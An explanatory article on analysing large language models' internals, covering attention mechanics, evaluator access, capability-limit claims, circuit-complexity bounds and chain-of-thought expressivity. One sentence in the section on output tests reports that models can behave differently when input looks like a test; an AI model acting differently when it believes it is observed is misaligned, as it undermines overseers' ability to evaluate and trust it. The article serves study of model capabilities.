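# Mathematical and analytical tools for studying the internals of large language models

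## What can be measured inside a language model, and what counts as a result

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all well-known models use some version of the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. People design the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. Studying a model's internals means working out, from the architecture and these numbers, what the model computes and what it can't.

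Two groups of researchers study the internals of large language models. Theorists treat the transformer as a mathematical object and prove which problems it can or can't solve. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability take a trained model, record the numbers it computes while it processes text, change some of them and see how the output changes. Both approaches are older than large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey of interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that Minsky and Papert were working out which functions early networks could represent in 1969, and that by 1991 Elman was following the hidden states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word.

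### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network over the text so far. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equations.

The text first becomes tokens: words, word fragments, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry, and the model looks up the row for each token. That row is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, a running vector that every later layer reads from and adds to. (Information about word order enters either here or inside attention, depending on the model.)

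Then come the layers. Each one has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, usually called the MLP, which works on every position separately. If h is the residual stream going in, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at each position up to and including i, then divides each result by the square root of the head's dimension. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The head averages the value vectors using those weights, and a fourth matrix maps the average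 back into the residual stream.

The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, usually producing a vector with more dimensions. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (replacing negative numbers with zero, for instance) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Researchers call the entries after the nonlinear step neurons.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Ordinary code outside the network picks a token, either the most likely one or a random draw from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. This loop is all there is to text generation, and it matters a lot for questions about a model's limits, because a model that can write out its working before answering gets an extra forward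 pass for each token of that working.

The layers only add to the residual stream, so its final value equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. The unembedding is linear, so Ferrando and colleagues can split any logit into one contribution per component. This split needs some care because the equations above leave out normalisation steps, which rescale the vector by a factor that depends on the input. A component with a tiny direct contribution can also matter a great deal, because later layers use its output.

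### An attention step worked by hand

In this example, the input is the four tokens "1 0 1 =" and the residual stream has only two dimensions. The vector for "1" is (1, 0), the vector for "0" is (0, 1), and the vector for "=" is (0, 2). There is one attention head. Its query matrix swaps the two coordinates, its key matrix changes nothing, and its value matrix keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero. We will compute the update at the last position, where the query is (2, 0).

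| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.40 | (1, 0) |
| 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.40 | (1, 0) |
| = | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | (0, 0) |

The exponentials sum to 10.23, and dividing each by this sum gives the weights. The weighted average of the values is (0.80, 0), and adding it to the old vector (0, 2) gives (0.80, 2). The first coordinate at "=" was 0 and now carries information about the other positions. Changing the third token to "0" would make this coordinate 0.58.

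If the query were (0, 0) instead, every position would get a weight of 1/4. With equal weights, the head could count the 1s, because the coordinate would equal their share of the text, which is 0.50 before the change and 0.25 after it.

Suppose there are no more layers, and the unembedding gives the token "1" a logit equal to the first coordinate and the token "0" a logit of zero. The probabilities are then 0.69 for "1" and 0.31 for "0".

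### What there is to measure, and who can measure it

The matrices in that example are weights (also called parameters), which stay the same for every text. The numbers in the table are activations, which the model computes for this text. Researchers also work with gradients, which describe how much an output would change if an input, activation or weight changed very slightly. They use the training history too, meaning the data, the settings, and copies of the model saved during training (checkpoints).

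Weights can be read from a file without any input text. Activations require one forward pass per text and take up a lot of storage. In a model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, the residual stream alone produces about 131 million numbers for a thousand tokens. Gradients also require a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass, and they describe only small changes around one input. Training history is the hardest to obtain afterward, because if nobody saved it, the model has to be trained again.

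A neuroscientist would envy this data, but the numbers "don't add up to an explanation", according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. Researchers can still make progress because they can also edit weights and activations and run the model again, which is much harder to do with a brain.

What researchers can measure also depends on their access to the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, as Alibaba did with its Qwen2.5 family, anyone with the hardware can compute activations and gradients, though the training data is usually unavailable. That's why so much of the research concerns such models, or small ones that researchers trained themselves. The developer of a closed model decides what access outsiders get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports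 that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, which means they see inputs and outputs and sometimes the chain of thought. They also usually get days rather than weeks. Two evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

White-box access normally means access to the weights and full activations. The meaning of "grey-box" varies by source. Charnock and colleagues use it for partial access to internals, such as token probabilities or some activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the logs and prompts that a company holds when it deploys somebody else's model, without any access to internals.

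OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can get checkpoints, source code and training data where an assessment needs them, and Goodfire will analyse models during training runs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on security or intellectual-property grounds and chooses which staff Apollo may talk to. Very few people can therefore check a claim about the internals of a leading closed model by repeating the measurement.

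### What output tests leave open

One reason to study a model's internals, rather than only marking its answers, is that there can be too many problems to test. A tester could check a model's multiplication on all 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. But there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ordered pairs of nine-digit numbers, and checking them all would take over 25,000 years at a million multiplications a second, so any test of nine-digit multiplication can cover only a small sample.

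Checking a model's answers also tells us little about how it computed them, and the method determines what it does on untested inputs. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, checked every product up to a given size in the Qwen2.5 models. The models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters were both right on everything up to 20 × 20, so those products can't distinguish them. But the smaller model gave 42 for 1 × 21, which looks like a patchy memory of the times table. The larger model first failed at 34 × 29, giving 1006 instead of 986, which looks more like a dropped carry in a real procedure. Sato's reading is plausible, but it is still a guess based on outputs, and a different mechanism could produce the same errors.

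Results also depend on how the prompt is worded. Sato gave the 14-billion-parameter model the same multiplications in five wordings, and the size up to which it made no mistakes ranged from 26 to 43. The smallest model failed on 1 × 1 under one wording and got everything up to 10 × 10 right under another. A failure may therefore be due to the wording as much as to the model. Barez and colleagues point out that models can also behave differently when the input looks like a test.

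The same survey states that behavioural tests "can only confirm presence" of a capability, and lists verifying its absence as one of the goals of mechanistic analysis. The claim about tests is right for open-ended tasks, but it is less clear that mechanistic analysis does any better. Barez and colleagues also concede that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, and an incomplete explanation can miss the pathway that produces the capability.

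### Could it, would it, does it

People use "transformers can't do this" to make three different claims. They may mean that no setting of the weights would do the task (expressivity), that training on a finite amount of data doesn't find a setting that would (learnability), or that one particular trained model doesn't do it (performance).

The majority task is to decide whether more than half the bits in a string are 1s. The toy head above nearly answers the question of expressivity. If it uses equal weights and gives each "1" a value of +1 and each "0" a value of −1, the average is positive exactly when more than half the bits are 1s, given enough numerical precision (in a long string the average can be very close to zero). The other two questions require experiments. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on majority.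 The transformers learned the task and succeeded on strings longer than any in training. However, none of five pretrained language models solved it at 128 bits with reasoning switched off.

Small transformers can also fail where a pretrained model succeeds. They failed to find whether an edge joins two nodes in a listed graph, while at least one pretrained model succeeded. An architecture may also be able to express a solution that standard training doesn't find. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small transformer got under 1% accuracy with standard fine-tuning, while the same architecture got 100% with another training method.

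If an architecture cannot express a task, a model with that architecture cannot learn or perform the task under the same conditions, but being able to express a task guarantees neither. A model's failure at a task is therefore weak evidence, on its own, about what its architecture can express.

### Some inputs, all inputs, typical inputs

A claim also has to specify which inputs it covers. One example is enough to show that a model fails on some input, but showing that it succeeds on every input requires an exhaustive check or a proof. Showing that it succeeds on typical inputs requires a sample, a stated way of drawing it, and a pass mark. Altabaa and colleagues set the pass mark at 90% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy, which is 95% accuracy on a yes-or-no task with a 50% baseline.

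Even on small problems, models with the same average accuracy can differ in the range over which they make no mistakes. The largest Qwen2.5 model that Sato tested got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but was free of mistakes only up to 42 × 42. The 32-billion-parameter model had the same accuracy, but was free of mistakes only up to 33 × 33.

In the theories that Altabaa and colleagues compare, a proof that no transformer solves a task does not rule out a model that is excellent in practice. These theories concern a single transformer of fixed size that must handle inputs of every length, because a big enough model could store a table of answers for any one length. The proof therefore shows only that each such transformer fails on some input. That input might be ten tokens long or ten million, and the model might be right on nearly everything else.

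### What a claim about limits has to state

In *LLM Mental Math*, sanand0 (2025) informally tested language models on seven multiplication problems, the largest with two nine-digit numbers. No model solved the largest in May 2025, but by June 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 were getting all seven right, five times out of five. These results contradict the popular claim that language models cannot multiply. AIhub's *why chatgpt struggles with math* (2024) described GPT-4o as struggling even with four-digit numbers. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* made the general claim in its headline, but the research it covered was limited to multiplying two four-digit numbers and to a standard way of training.

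That result refutes the claim that no language model can get a nine-digit product right. But seven products can't show that a model gets every product right, and answers in that test could include written working. Sato found that GPT-5.2, when told to answer with only the integer, gave 10314 for 127 × 82; the correct answer is 10414. Sato also notes that if the same model had a calculator, its error-free range might have no limit. These findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different systems under different conditions.

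A capability limit is a claim that a stated system cannot do a stated task under stated conditions. The system includes the exact model version, any tools, the method for choosing tokens, and how much the model may write before answering. The task needs a set of inputs and a rule for marking. The conditions include the prompt and any extra training. Showing that the system cannot do the task, rather than that it did not, also requires an account of elicitation, meaning how hard anyone tried to bring the ability out. The four claims below are testable versions of the multiplication claim. Bai and colleagues' experiment supports the one about fine-tuning, and Sato's supports the one about 127 × 127. The other two only illustrate the form.

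| Claim | Question | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Every transformer of a stated fixed size gets some product wrong if it must answer without written steps | Expressivity | One setting of the weights, with a proof that it works at every length |
| Standard fine-tuning of a two-layer, four-head transformer leaves it under 1% accuracy on products of two four-digit numbers | Learnability | A training run of that kind that does better |
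| GPT-5.2, under Sato's answer-only prompt and without tools, gets at least one product up to 127 × 127 wrong | Performance | A complete check with no errors |
| No prompt gets GPT-5.2 above 99% on four-digit products without tools or written steps | Performance, over all prompts | One prompt that does |

When a capability is dangerous, the claim that matters most is that no prompt can elicit it. This claim is also the hardest to support, because however many prompts have failed, an untried one could still succeed and disprove it.

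## Deriving what one forward pass can compute

To prove that no setting of the weights lets a transformer do a task, a theorist first replaces the transformer with a simplified model that is easier to reason about. The theorist chooses how each head selects the positions it attends to, how many bits represent each number, whether a position can attend to later ones, and how the model encodes each token's position. The number of layers stays fixed while the input length n grows without limit.

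Theorists can then prove upper and lower bounds on what this idealised transformer can compute. For an upper bound, they show that a weaker and better understood kind of machine can imitate every step of the forward pass. If that machine can't do a task, neither can the transformer. For a lower bound, they choose specific weights and prove that a transformer with those weights does the task for inputs of every length.

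Much of this work uses two small tasks on strings of bits: determining whether more than half the bits are 1s (MAJORITY) and determining whether the number of 1s is odd (PARITY). The string 1011010 has four 1s among its seven bits, so the answer is yes for MAJORITY and no for PARITY.

### MAJORITY with a single head

A lower bound for MAJORITY needs only the equal-weight head described earlier, which we get by setting the query matrix to zero. If the value at each position is the bit at that position, the head returns 4/7 on the input 1011010. The MLP subtracts 1/2, leaving 1/14, which is positive, so the answer is yes.

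With exact arithmetic, these weights work at any length, but the margin shrinks as the string gets longer. When n is odd, the smallest possible majority is (n + 1)/2 ones, which puts the average only 1/(2n) above 1/2.

| Length n | Smallest winning margin | Bits needed after the binary point |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.071 | 4 |
| 1,001 | 0.0005 | 11 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.0000005 | 21 |

The number of bits needed grows like log n, so theorists often assume that precision grows at that rate. With a fixed number of bits, the construction fails when n is large enough. For example, with 8 bits after the binary point, 1/n rounds to zero once n passes 512, and the head can no longer spread its attention evenly.

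Floating-point numbers can represent much smaller weights, but rounding can cause errors when the model adds them up. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a tiny format that cannot represent 9 and rounds it to 8. A running total of 1s in that format stops at 8, however many more 1s are added.

### Hard attention, star-free languages and AC0

Many of the older impossibility proofs use a cruder kind of attention, called unique hard attention, in which each head copies the value from the one position with the highest score. This turns the forward pass into a series of discrete choices, which are much easier to analyse than weighted averages.

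If such a model also has masking (each position can look only backwards) and no information about position, it recognises exactly the star-free languages, as Altabaa and colleagues recount. A language here is the set of strings for which the answer is yes. Membership in a star-free language can depend on order, such as whether a 1 comes somewhere before a 0, but not on counting in cycles, such as whether the number of 1s so far is even. Neither PARITY nor MAJORITY is star-free.

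When the model has no masking, theorists compare it with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates with no loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit handles one input length, so a task needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. AC0 is the class of tasks that circuits of fixed depth and size polynomial in n can do using NOT gates and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs.

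*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the simulation. The theorist builds a small circuit for each operation within a layer, including the one that finds the highest score, then connects the circuits and stacks the layers. The number of layers doesn't depend on n, so the depth of the full circuit doesn't either. In the 1980s mathematicians proved that AC0 contains neither PARITY nor MAJORITY, so no transformer with unique hard attention can compute either one at every input length, even with unlimited precision.

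The head that computes MAJORITY above is consistent with this result because it takes an average, which a head that copies one position can't do. Language models use softmax attention, so an impossibility proof for hard attention doesn't automatically apply to them.

### Softmax attention and TC0

A softmax head has to add up n numbers and divide. AND, OR and NOT gates can't do this in fixed depth, but they can with a gate that outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Adding this gate to AC0 gives the class TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that TC0 circuits can simulate softmax transformers whose precision grows like log n.

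They also proved that a program with very little memory can write out the circuit for each input length. Theorists call this condition uniformity. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that without it, the circuit for length N could store whether the Nth possible computer program ever halts, which no algorithm can work out in general.

PARITY is in TC0. One circuit that computes it has a gate for each number k from 1 to n, which turns on when at least k of the bits are 1s. (A majority gate with some constant inputs can do this.) The count of 1s is odd exactly when, for some odd k, gate k is on and gate k + 1 is off. On 1011010, gates 1 to 4 are on and the rest are off, so the count is 4, which is even. The circuit's depth is the same for every n, and the number of gates grows in proportion to n.

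PARITY is in TC0, so the TC0 upper bound doesn't rule it out, but showing that a transformer can compute PARITY requires constructing one that does. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) note in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* that a masked softmax transformer can compute it with a width that grows only as a power of log n. Whether a transformer can compute PARITY therefore depends on the type of attention it uses.

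People sometimes take these upper bounds to rule out more than they do. Multi-digit addition is in AC0, because a carry reaches a column exactly when some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it along, which is an OR of ANDs. Yet *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the things that a transformer of fixed depth cannot compute in one pass. Multiplication of two numbers of any length is in TC0, so the TC0 bound does not support the claim that every transformer of a fixed size must get some product wrong without written steps.

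### Counting programs, messages and bandwidth

C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs compile into masked softmax transformers, so writing a program for a function proves that such a transformer can compute it. Its central operation counts how many positions so far satisfy some condition, and the compiler turns each count into a head with uniform attention. A program for MAJORITY counts the 1s and the 0s and compares the totals, which are 4 and 3 for the input 1011010.

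C-RASP cannot look something up by its content, which softmax heads do easily. Altabaa and colleagues proved that one such retrieval task requires a C-RASP program of exponential size, while a softmax transformer handles it efficiently. The lack of a C-RASP program for a task therefore doesn't prove that transformers can't do it.

Massively parallel computation (MPC) was originally a model of large computer clusters. In each round, every machine does unlimited computation on its small part of the data, then exchanges a limited amount of data with the others. The fewer rounds a protocol needs, the more efficient it is. A protocol with R rounds can be converted into an unmasked transformer with a number of layers proportional to R, and a transformer can also be converted into a protocol. Because the unlimited computation within each machine corresponds to an MLP that can compute anything, MPC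 is the most permissive of these models, and its upper bound rules out very little.

BAPO, short for bounded attention prefix oracle, limits how much information passes from earlier text to later text. Wherever the input is cut, the later part receives a summary of the earlier part in a fixed number of bits, plus a fixed number of tokens it selects from the earlier part. PARITY is easy under this rule because one bit can record whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. If 1011010 is cut into 1011 and 010, the summary is "odd", and the remaining 1 makes the total even. MAJORITY is hard because the later part needs the running count, which takes more bits as the string grows.

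| Formal model | Main assumption | Proved relation to transformers | MAJORITY | PARITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each head copies one earlier position | Exact match | Outside | Outside |
| AC0 | Each head copies one position, without masking | Upper bound | Outside | Outside |
| TC0 | Softmax, with about log n bits per number | Upper bound | Inside | Inside |
| C-RASP | Each head averages evenly over the text so far | Lower bound | Inside | Outside |
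| MPC | Limited messages, unlimited local computation | Upper bound | Inside | Inside |
| BAPO | Fixed bandwidth from earlier to later text | None | Outside | Inside |

If the model matches transformers exactly, "outside" means that a transformer can't do the task and "inside" means that it can. If the model is only an upper bound, only "outside" proves anything about transformers, and if it is only a lower bound, only "inside" does. Neither does for BAPO, because nobody has established a formal link between it and transformers. Its creators offer it as a hypothesis about where language models struggle.

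### Composing two functions in one layer

Suppose a prompt lists the mother of each of n people, then the professions of n possible mothers, and ends by asking for the profession of John's mother. The answer is f(g(x)), where x is John, g gives the mother and f gives the profession. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single attention layer cannot always get this right if

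H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n,

where H is the number of heads, d is the length of the vector each head returns, and p is the number of bits per number. (The theorem calls d the embedding dimension, but what the proof counts is the output of each head.)

The proof imagines three people. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier knows x and has to produce the answer. Faye and Grace also know x. They can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Together they can act out the attention layer, because the output of a head at the query position is

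y = (F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′).

Here F is the sum of Faye's value vectors, each multiplied by its exponentiated score, and F′ is the sum of those exponentiated scores. G, G′, X and X′ are defined the same way for the other two. For each head, Faye needs to send only the d numbers in F and the number F′, so her whole message is H(d + 1)p bits long.

Even if Grace tells Xavier g(x) and we don't count the bits she sends, he still knows nothing about f except what Faye sent. There are nⁿ possible functions f, and telling them all apart takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye's message is shorter than that, two different functions must produce the same message. These two functions differ at some input z. When g(x) = z, Xavier gives the same answer for both, so he is wrong for one of them.

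For a layer with 32 heads that each return 128 numbers, at 16 bits per number, the left side is 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits, and n log₂ n exceeds this at about 5,335 people. The theorem also gives a lower bound on the error rate, averaged over random functions and queries. If R is the shortfall, n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p, the layer is wrong at least R/(3n log₂ n) of the time, which is about 4% for 6,000 people and 17% for 10,000.

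These are realistic sizes, which is unusual in this field. But a second layer removes the obstacle. In a single layer, the head's attention is set before the query position holds the name of John's mother. If the question had named her, one head could look up her profession directly. With two layers, the first fetches the name and the second uses it to look up the profession. The vectors only need room to store a name, which takes 14 bits for 10,000 people. Peng and colleagues suspected that models with several layers have the same weakness, but said their proof covers only one layer.

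### Composing many functions in several layers

Chen and colleagues extended the argument to any fixed number of layers, L. Their task is a chain of L function applications, where each step takes the previous result and a piece of the query. The prompt gives the functions in reverse order and the query last. Because of masking, the positions that describe the functions can't attend to the query, so the computation there can't select the parts that the query requires. The proof bounds how much information the later positions can gain in each layer, and shows that some inputs with different answers produce the same state at the final position after L layers.

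A masked transformer with L layers cannot do the task when Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where n is now the length of the prompt. A transformer with L + 1 layers can, and its width needs to grow only as a power of log n. A single-layer transformer can also do the task if it writes out its intermediate results. The impossibility result was the first proof of a limit on masked transformers with several layers that didn't rely on an unproved conjecture.

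But the exponent is very small, at 1/16 for one layer and 1/256 for two. With Hdp = 65,536, as in the last example, the theorem applies to a one-layer model only when the prompt is at least 10⁷⁷ tokens long, and to a two-layer model of the same width only at about 10¹²³³ tokens. Models may fail on far shorter prompts, as one-layer models provably do, but this theorem doesn't show at what length. It establishes that no fixed number of layers is enough for every chain unless the width grows substantially with the prompt, but it doesn't limit what models of this width can do on prompts of realistic length.

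### Which assumptions reverse a verdict

Precision makes the biggest difference. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with a fixed number of bits, softmax transformers are again limited to AC0, so they can't compute MAJORITY or PARITY, even if their width grows polynomially with n. Svete and colleagues sharpened this for padded transformers, whose input ends with a long run of filler tokens that provide extra positions for computation. These transformers compute exactly AC0 with fixed precision and exactly TC0 with precision that grows like log n. Both results hold for any width, as long as each position has enough bits in total to encode which position it is, and whether the head uses softmax or averages over all the positions tied for the highest score.

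In the composition bound, by contrast, width and precision are almost interchangeable. Doubling the number of heads helps exactly as much as doubling the bits per number, because the proof only counts how many bits reach the query position. MAJORITY requires adding many small numbers, and the rounding in each sum causes the errors.

Neither idealisation of precision matches real models exactly, because real models have a fixed number of bits and a maximum input length. Which one fits better depends on the number format. The 32-bit floating-point format has 24 significant bits and can represent every integer up to about 16.8 million, so a model that keeps its sums in that format is closer to the log n assumption at the prompt lengths people use.

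Masking matters most when the question comes after the material. Chen and colleagues found that, again at small width, an unmasked transformer can compute their chain of L functions with a number of layers proportional to log L, while a masked one with L layers cannot. Almost all the best-known language models use masking. Limits on unmasked transformers are much harder to prove, because strong ones would imply new limits on threshold circuits, which mathematicians have failed to prove for decades.

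Positional encodings, the numbers that tell a model where each token is, can by themselves determine whether a model can recognise a language. For example, the set of even-length strings isn't star-free, so masked hard attention can't recognise it without positional information. It can if the encoding alternates between 0 and 1, because the value at the last position shows whether the length is even.

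A second case comes from Ahvonen and colleagues, who compare models without positional encodings. With arbitrary precision, such models can test whether a text has more a's than b's, but not whether it has exactly five a's, because averages give only proportions and five a's in ten tokens look the same as ten in twenty. With fixed floating-point precision, they can test for exactly five a's but not for more a's than b's, because their totals stop growing at some cap but can still be exact below it. If the first position is marked with a 1 and every other position with a 0, the average of the marks is 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. The share of a's minus five times that average is zero exactly when there are five a's, so the model with arbitrary precision can then do both tests.

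### What still rests on conjectures

The hard-attention results and both composition bounds are unconditional, but most other well-known limits on softmax transformers depend on how TC0 compares with larger classes. The nearest of these is NC1, the class of tasks that circuits can do with depth proportional to log n when each gate takes at most two inputs. Evaluating a nested logical formula is a typical hard task in NC1. NC1 contains every task in TC0, and most researchers believe it also contains tasks outside TC0, but nobody has proved this. If the two classes were equal, the TC0 bound would no longer exclude formula evaluation.

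Peng and colleagues prove a result of this kind for transformers with any fixed number of layers. A program can carry out the forward pass with memory proportional to log n, so every task such a transformer can do is in L, the class of tasks that need only that much memory. Deciding whether a chain of permitted steps leads from one point to another is among the hardest tasks in NL, the class for machines that have the same memory but can also guess. No such transformer can do this on every input unless L equals NL. Nor can one evaluate arbitrary circuits unless L equals P, the class of tasks that a computer can do in polynomial time.

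Peng and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why language models have trouble with multiplication, since multiplying numbers is a case of evaluating a circuit. That part of the argument is weak, because the difficulty of evaluating arbitrary circuits doesn't carry over to multiplication, which is in TC0 and uses the same circuit for all numbers of a given length.

*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) still described proving strong lower bounds against TC0 as a central open problem. The known lower bounds on the number of wires in TC0 circuits are only slightly above n, while simulating a single attention layer takes about n² wires.

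AI systems then proved several major results in complexity theory in the autumn, but none of those described here settles whether TC0 differs from NC1. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published proofs that VP differs from VNP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* explains that this is the counterpart of P versus NP for polynomials and arithmetic operations, and that proving it doesn't settle P versus NP.

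A day later OpenAI published a proof about matrix multiplication that turned out to contain a bound on ordinary Boolean circuits. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that checking a list for duplicates takes at least n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some positive constant a. Earlier bounds for comparable problems had grown only in proportion to n. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, one of the researchers who spotted the result, told New Scientist that the odds of resolving P versus NP may have gone from 1% to 5%. But this bound can't separate TC0 from NC1, because a circuit can compare every pair of entries at once, which already puts finding duplicates in AC0.

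*A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) proves unconditionally that some problem in NE, the class of problems nondeterministic machines can solve in exponential time, needs circuits with more than 2ⁿ/(2n) gates at infinitely many input lengths. Polynomial-size circuits can simulate any softmax transformer with log n precision, so no such transformer solves that problem. However, the problem is far harder than anything people would expect a language model to answer in one pass.

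Conjectures of this sort can also turn out to be false. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* covers a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Hundreds of papers had relied on that hypothesis, which holds that certain problems can't be solved much faster than by exhaustive search. None of the limits on transformers above depends on it, but like the conjectures behind those limits, it had wide support. A claim that no transformer can trace a path through a graph should therefore include the condition "unless L equals NL".

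## Deriving what written steps and extra depth add

The limits above apply to a single forward pass, where every calculation has to fit into a fixed number of layers. A model that writes a chain of thought runs a forward pass for each token and feeds that token into the next pass. A result that took every layer to compute can therefore be an input to the first layer of the next pass. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. A three-layer model that writes 100 tokens before a one-token answer can do 303 layers of work in sequence instead of three.

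The written token is the only route from the top of the network back to the bottom. Attention can't provide one, because each layer at a new position receives from earlier positions only what the layer below produced there. The third layer, for example, receives only the second layer's outputs.

### PARITY, one bit at a time

To find the PARITY of 1011, a model can write the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, giving 1, 1, 0, 1. The last token, 1, means that the number of 1s is odd. After the first token, the model compares the token it just wrote with the next unread bit, and writes 0 if they are equal and 1 otherwise. For the third token both are 1, so it writes 0. The work per token stays the same however long the string is.

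The tricky part is finding the next unread bit. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) use heads that average over the tokens so far, so that the third input position and the third written position both compute the fraction 1/3. With a plain dot product, the head would attend most to the first position, whose fraction is 1, because 1/3 × 1 is larger than 1/3 × 1/3. Normalisation fixes this by first rescaling the pairs (1/3, 1) and (1, 1) to the same length, which makes the dot product largest when the two fractions are equal.

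### Composing permutations of five objects

A softmax transformer with enough precision can solve PARITY in one pass by counting, since the order of the bits doesn't matter, so PARITY doesn't show clearly what written steps add. The harder example is to decide whether a list of n permutations of five objects, applied in turn, puts every object back where it started.

Here the order of the moves does matter. Starting from the cards ABCDE, swapping the first two and then moving the first card to third place gives ACBDE, but doing the same two moves in the opposite order gives CBADE. Barrington proved in 1986 that this task is among the hardest in NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer under the TC0 bound can do it in one pass for sequences of every length. A chain of thought makes the task easy because the model can write the current arrangement after each move, and there are only 120 possible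 arrangements.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to compute the final arrangement. The transformers solved the task with a chain, but without one their accuracy was mostly around 20%, which is what guessing one number out of five would give. The chain also gives the model more to learn from, so the researchers ran a control in which the model had to predict the running arrangement at each input position but couldn't read its predictions back. Models trained this way didn't solve the task, though the same control worked at moderate lengths on adding numbers modulo 7, where order doesn't matter.

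*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports a similar result for a wider family of these problems. Small transformers got every answer right with a chain, at every input length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased it. The accuracy of open-weight reasoning models also fell to baseline without a chain, and a chain of bounded length helped them less as the input grew.

### What a given number of steps buys

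Let CoT(t) be the class of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t tokens, where t depends on the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors,

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²),

where TIME(t) is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps. For the left side, the transformer writes one token per machine step, recording what the machine wrote and which way it moved, and uses attention to find the latest change to the current cell. The right side holds because an ordinary program can run the transformer, and each token attends to every earlier one.

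| Tokens written | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| About log n | Nothing outside L |
| About n | Every regular language, and nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

A regular language is one that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading the string once. PARITY needs two states, and the permutation task needs 120.

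These results assume that the bits per number grow as the logarithm of the total text length. The constructions for linear and polynomial chains also assume heads that split their attention equally among the top-scoring positions, and normalisation that can act on a chosen part of the vector. Standard models have neither feature. For unlimited chains, Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that covers ordinary softmax attention.

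A logarithmic number of steps adds little because there are few possible chains. Ten binary tokens allow only 1,024 chains, so a circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one the model would produce. Li and colleagues used this argument to show that transformers with a fixed number of bits per number stay inside AC0 even with log n steps. With about n steps, these transformers can compute PARITY, which is proven to be outside AC0, so the benefit of written steps is unconditional in this setting. With log n precision, the benefit for regular languages depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different.

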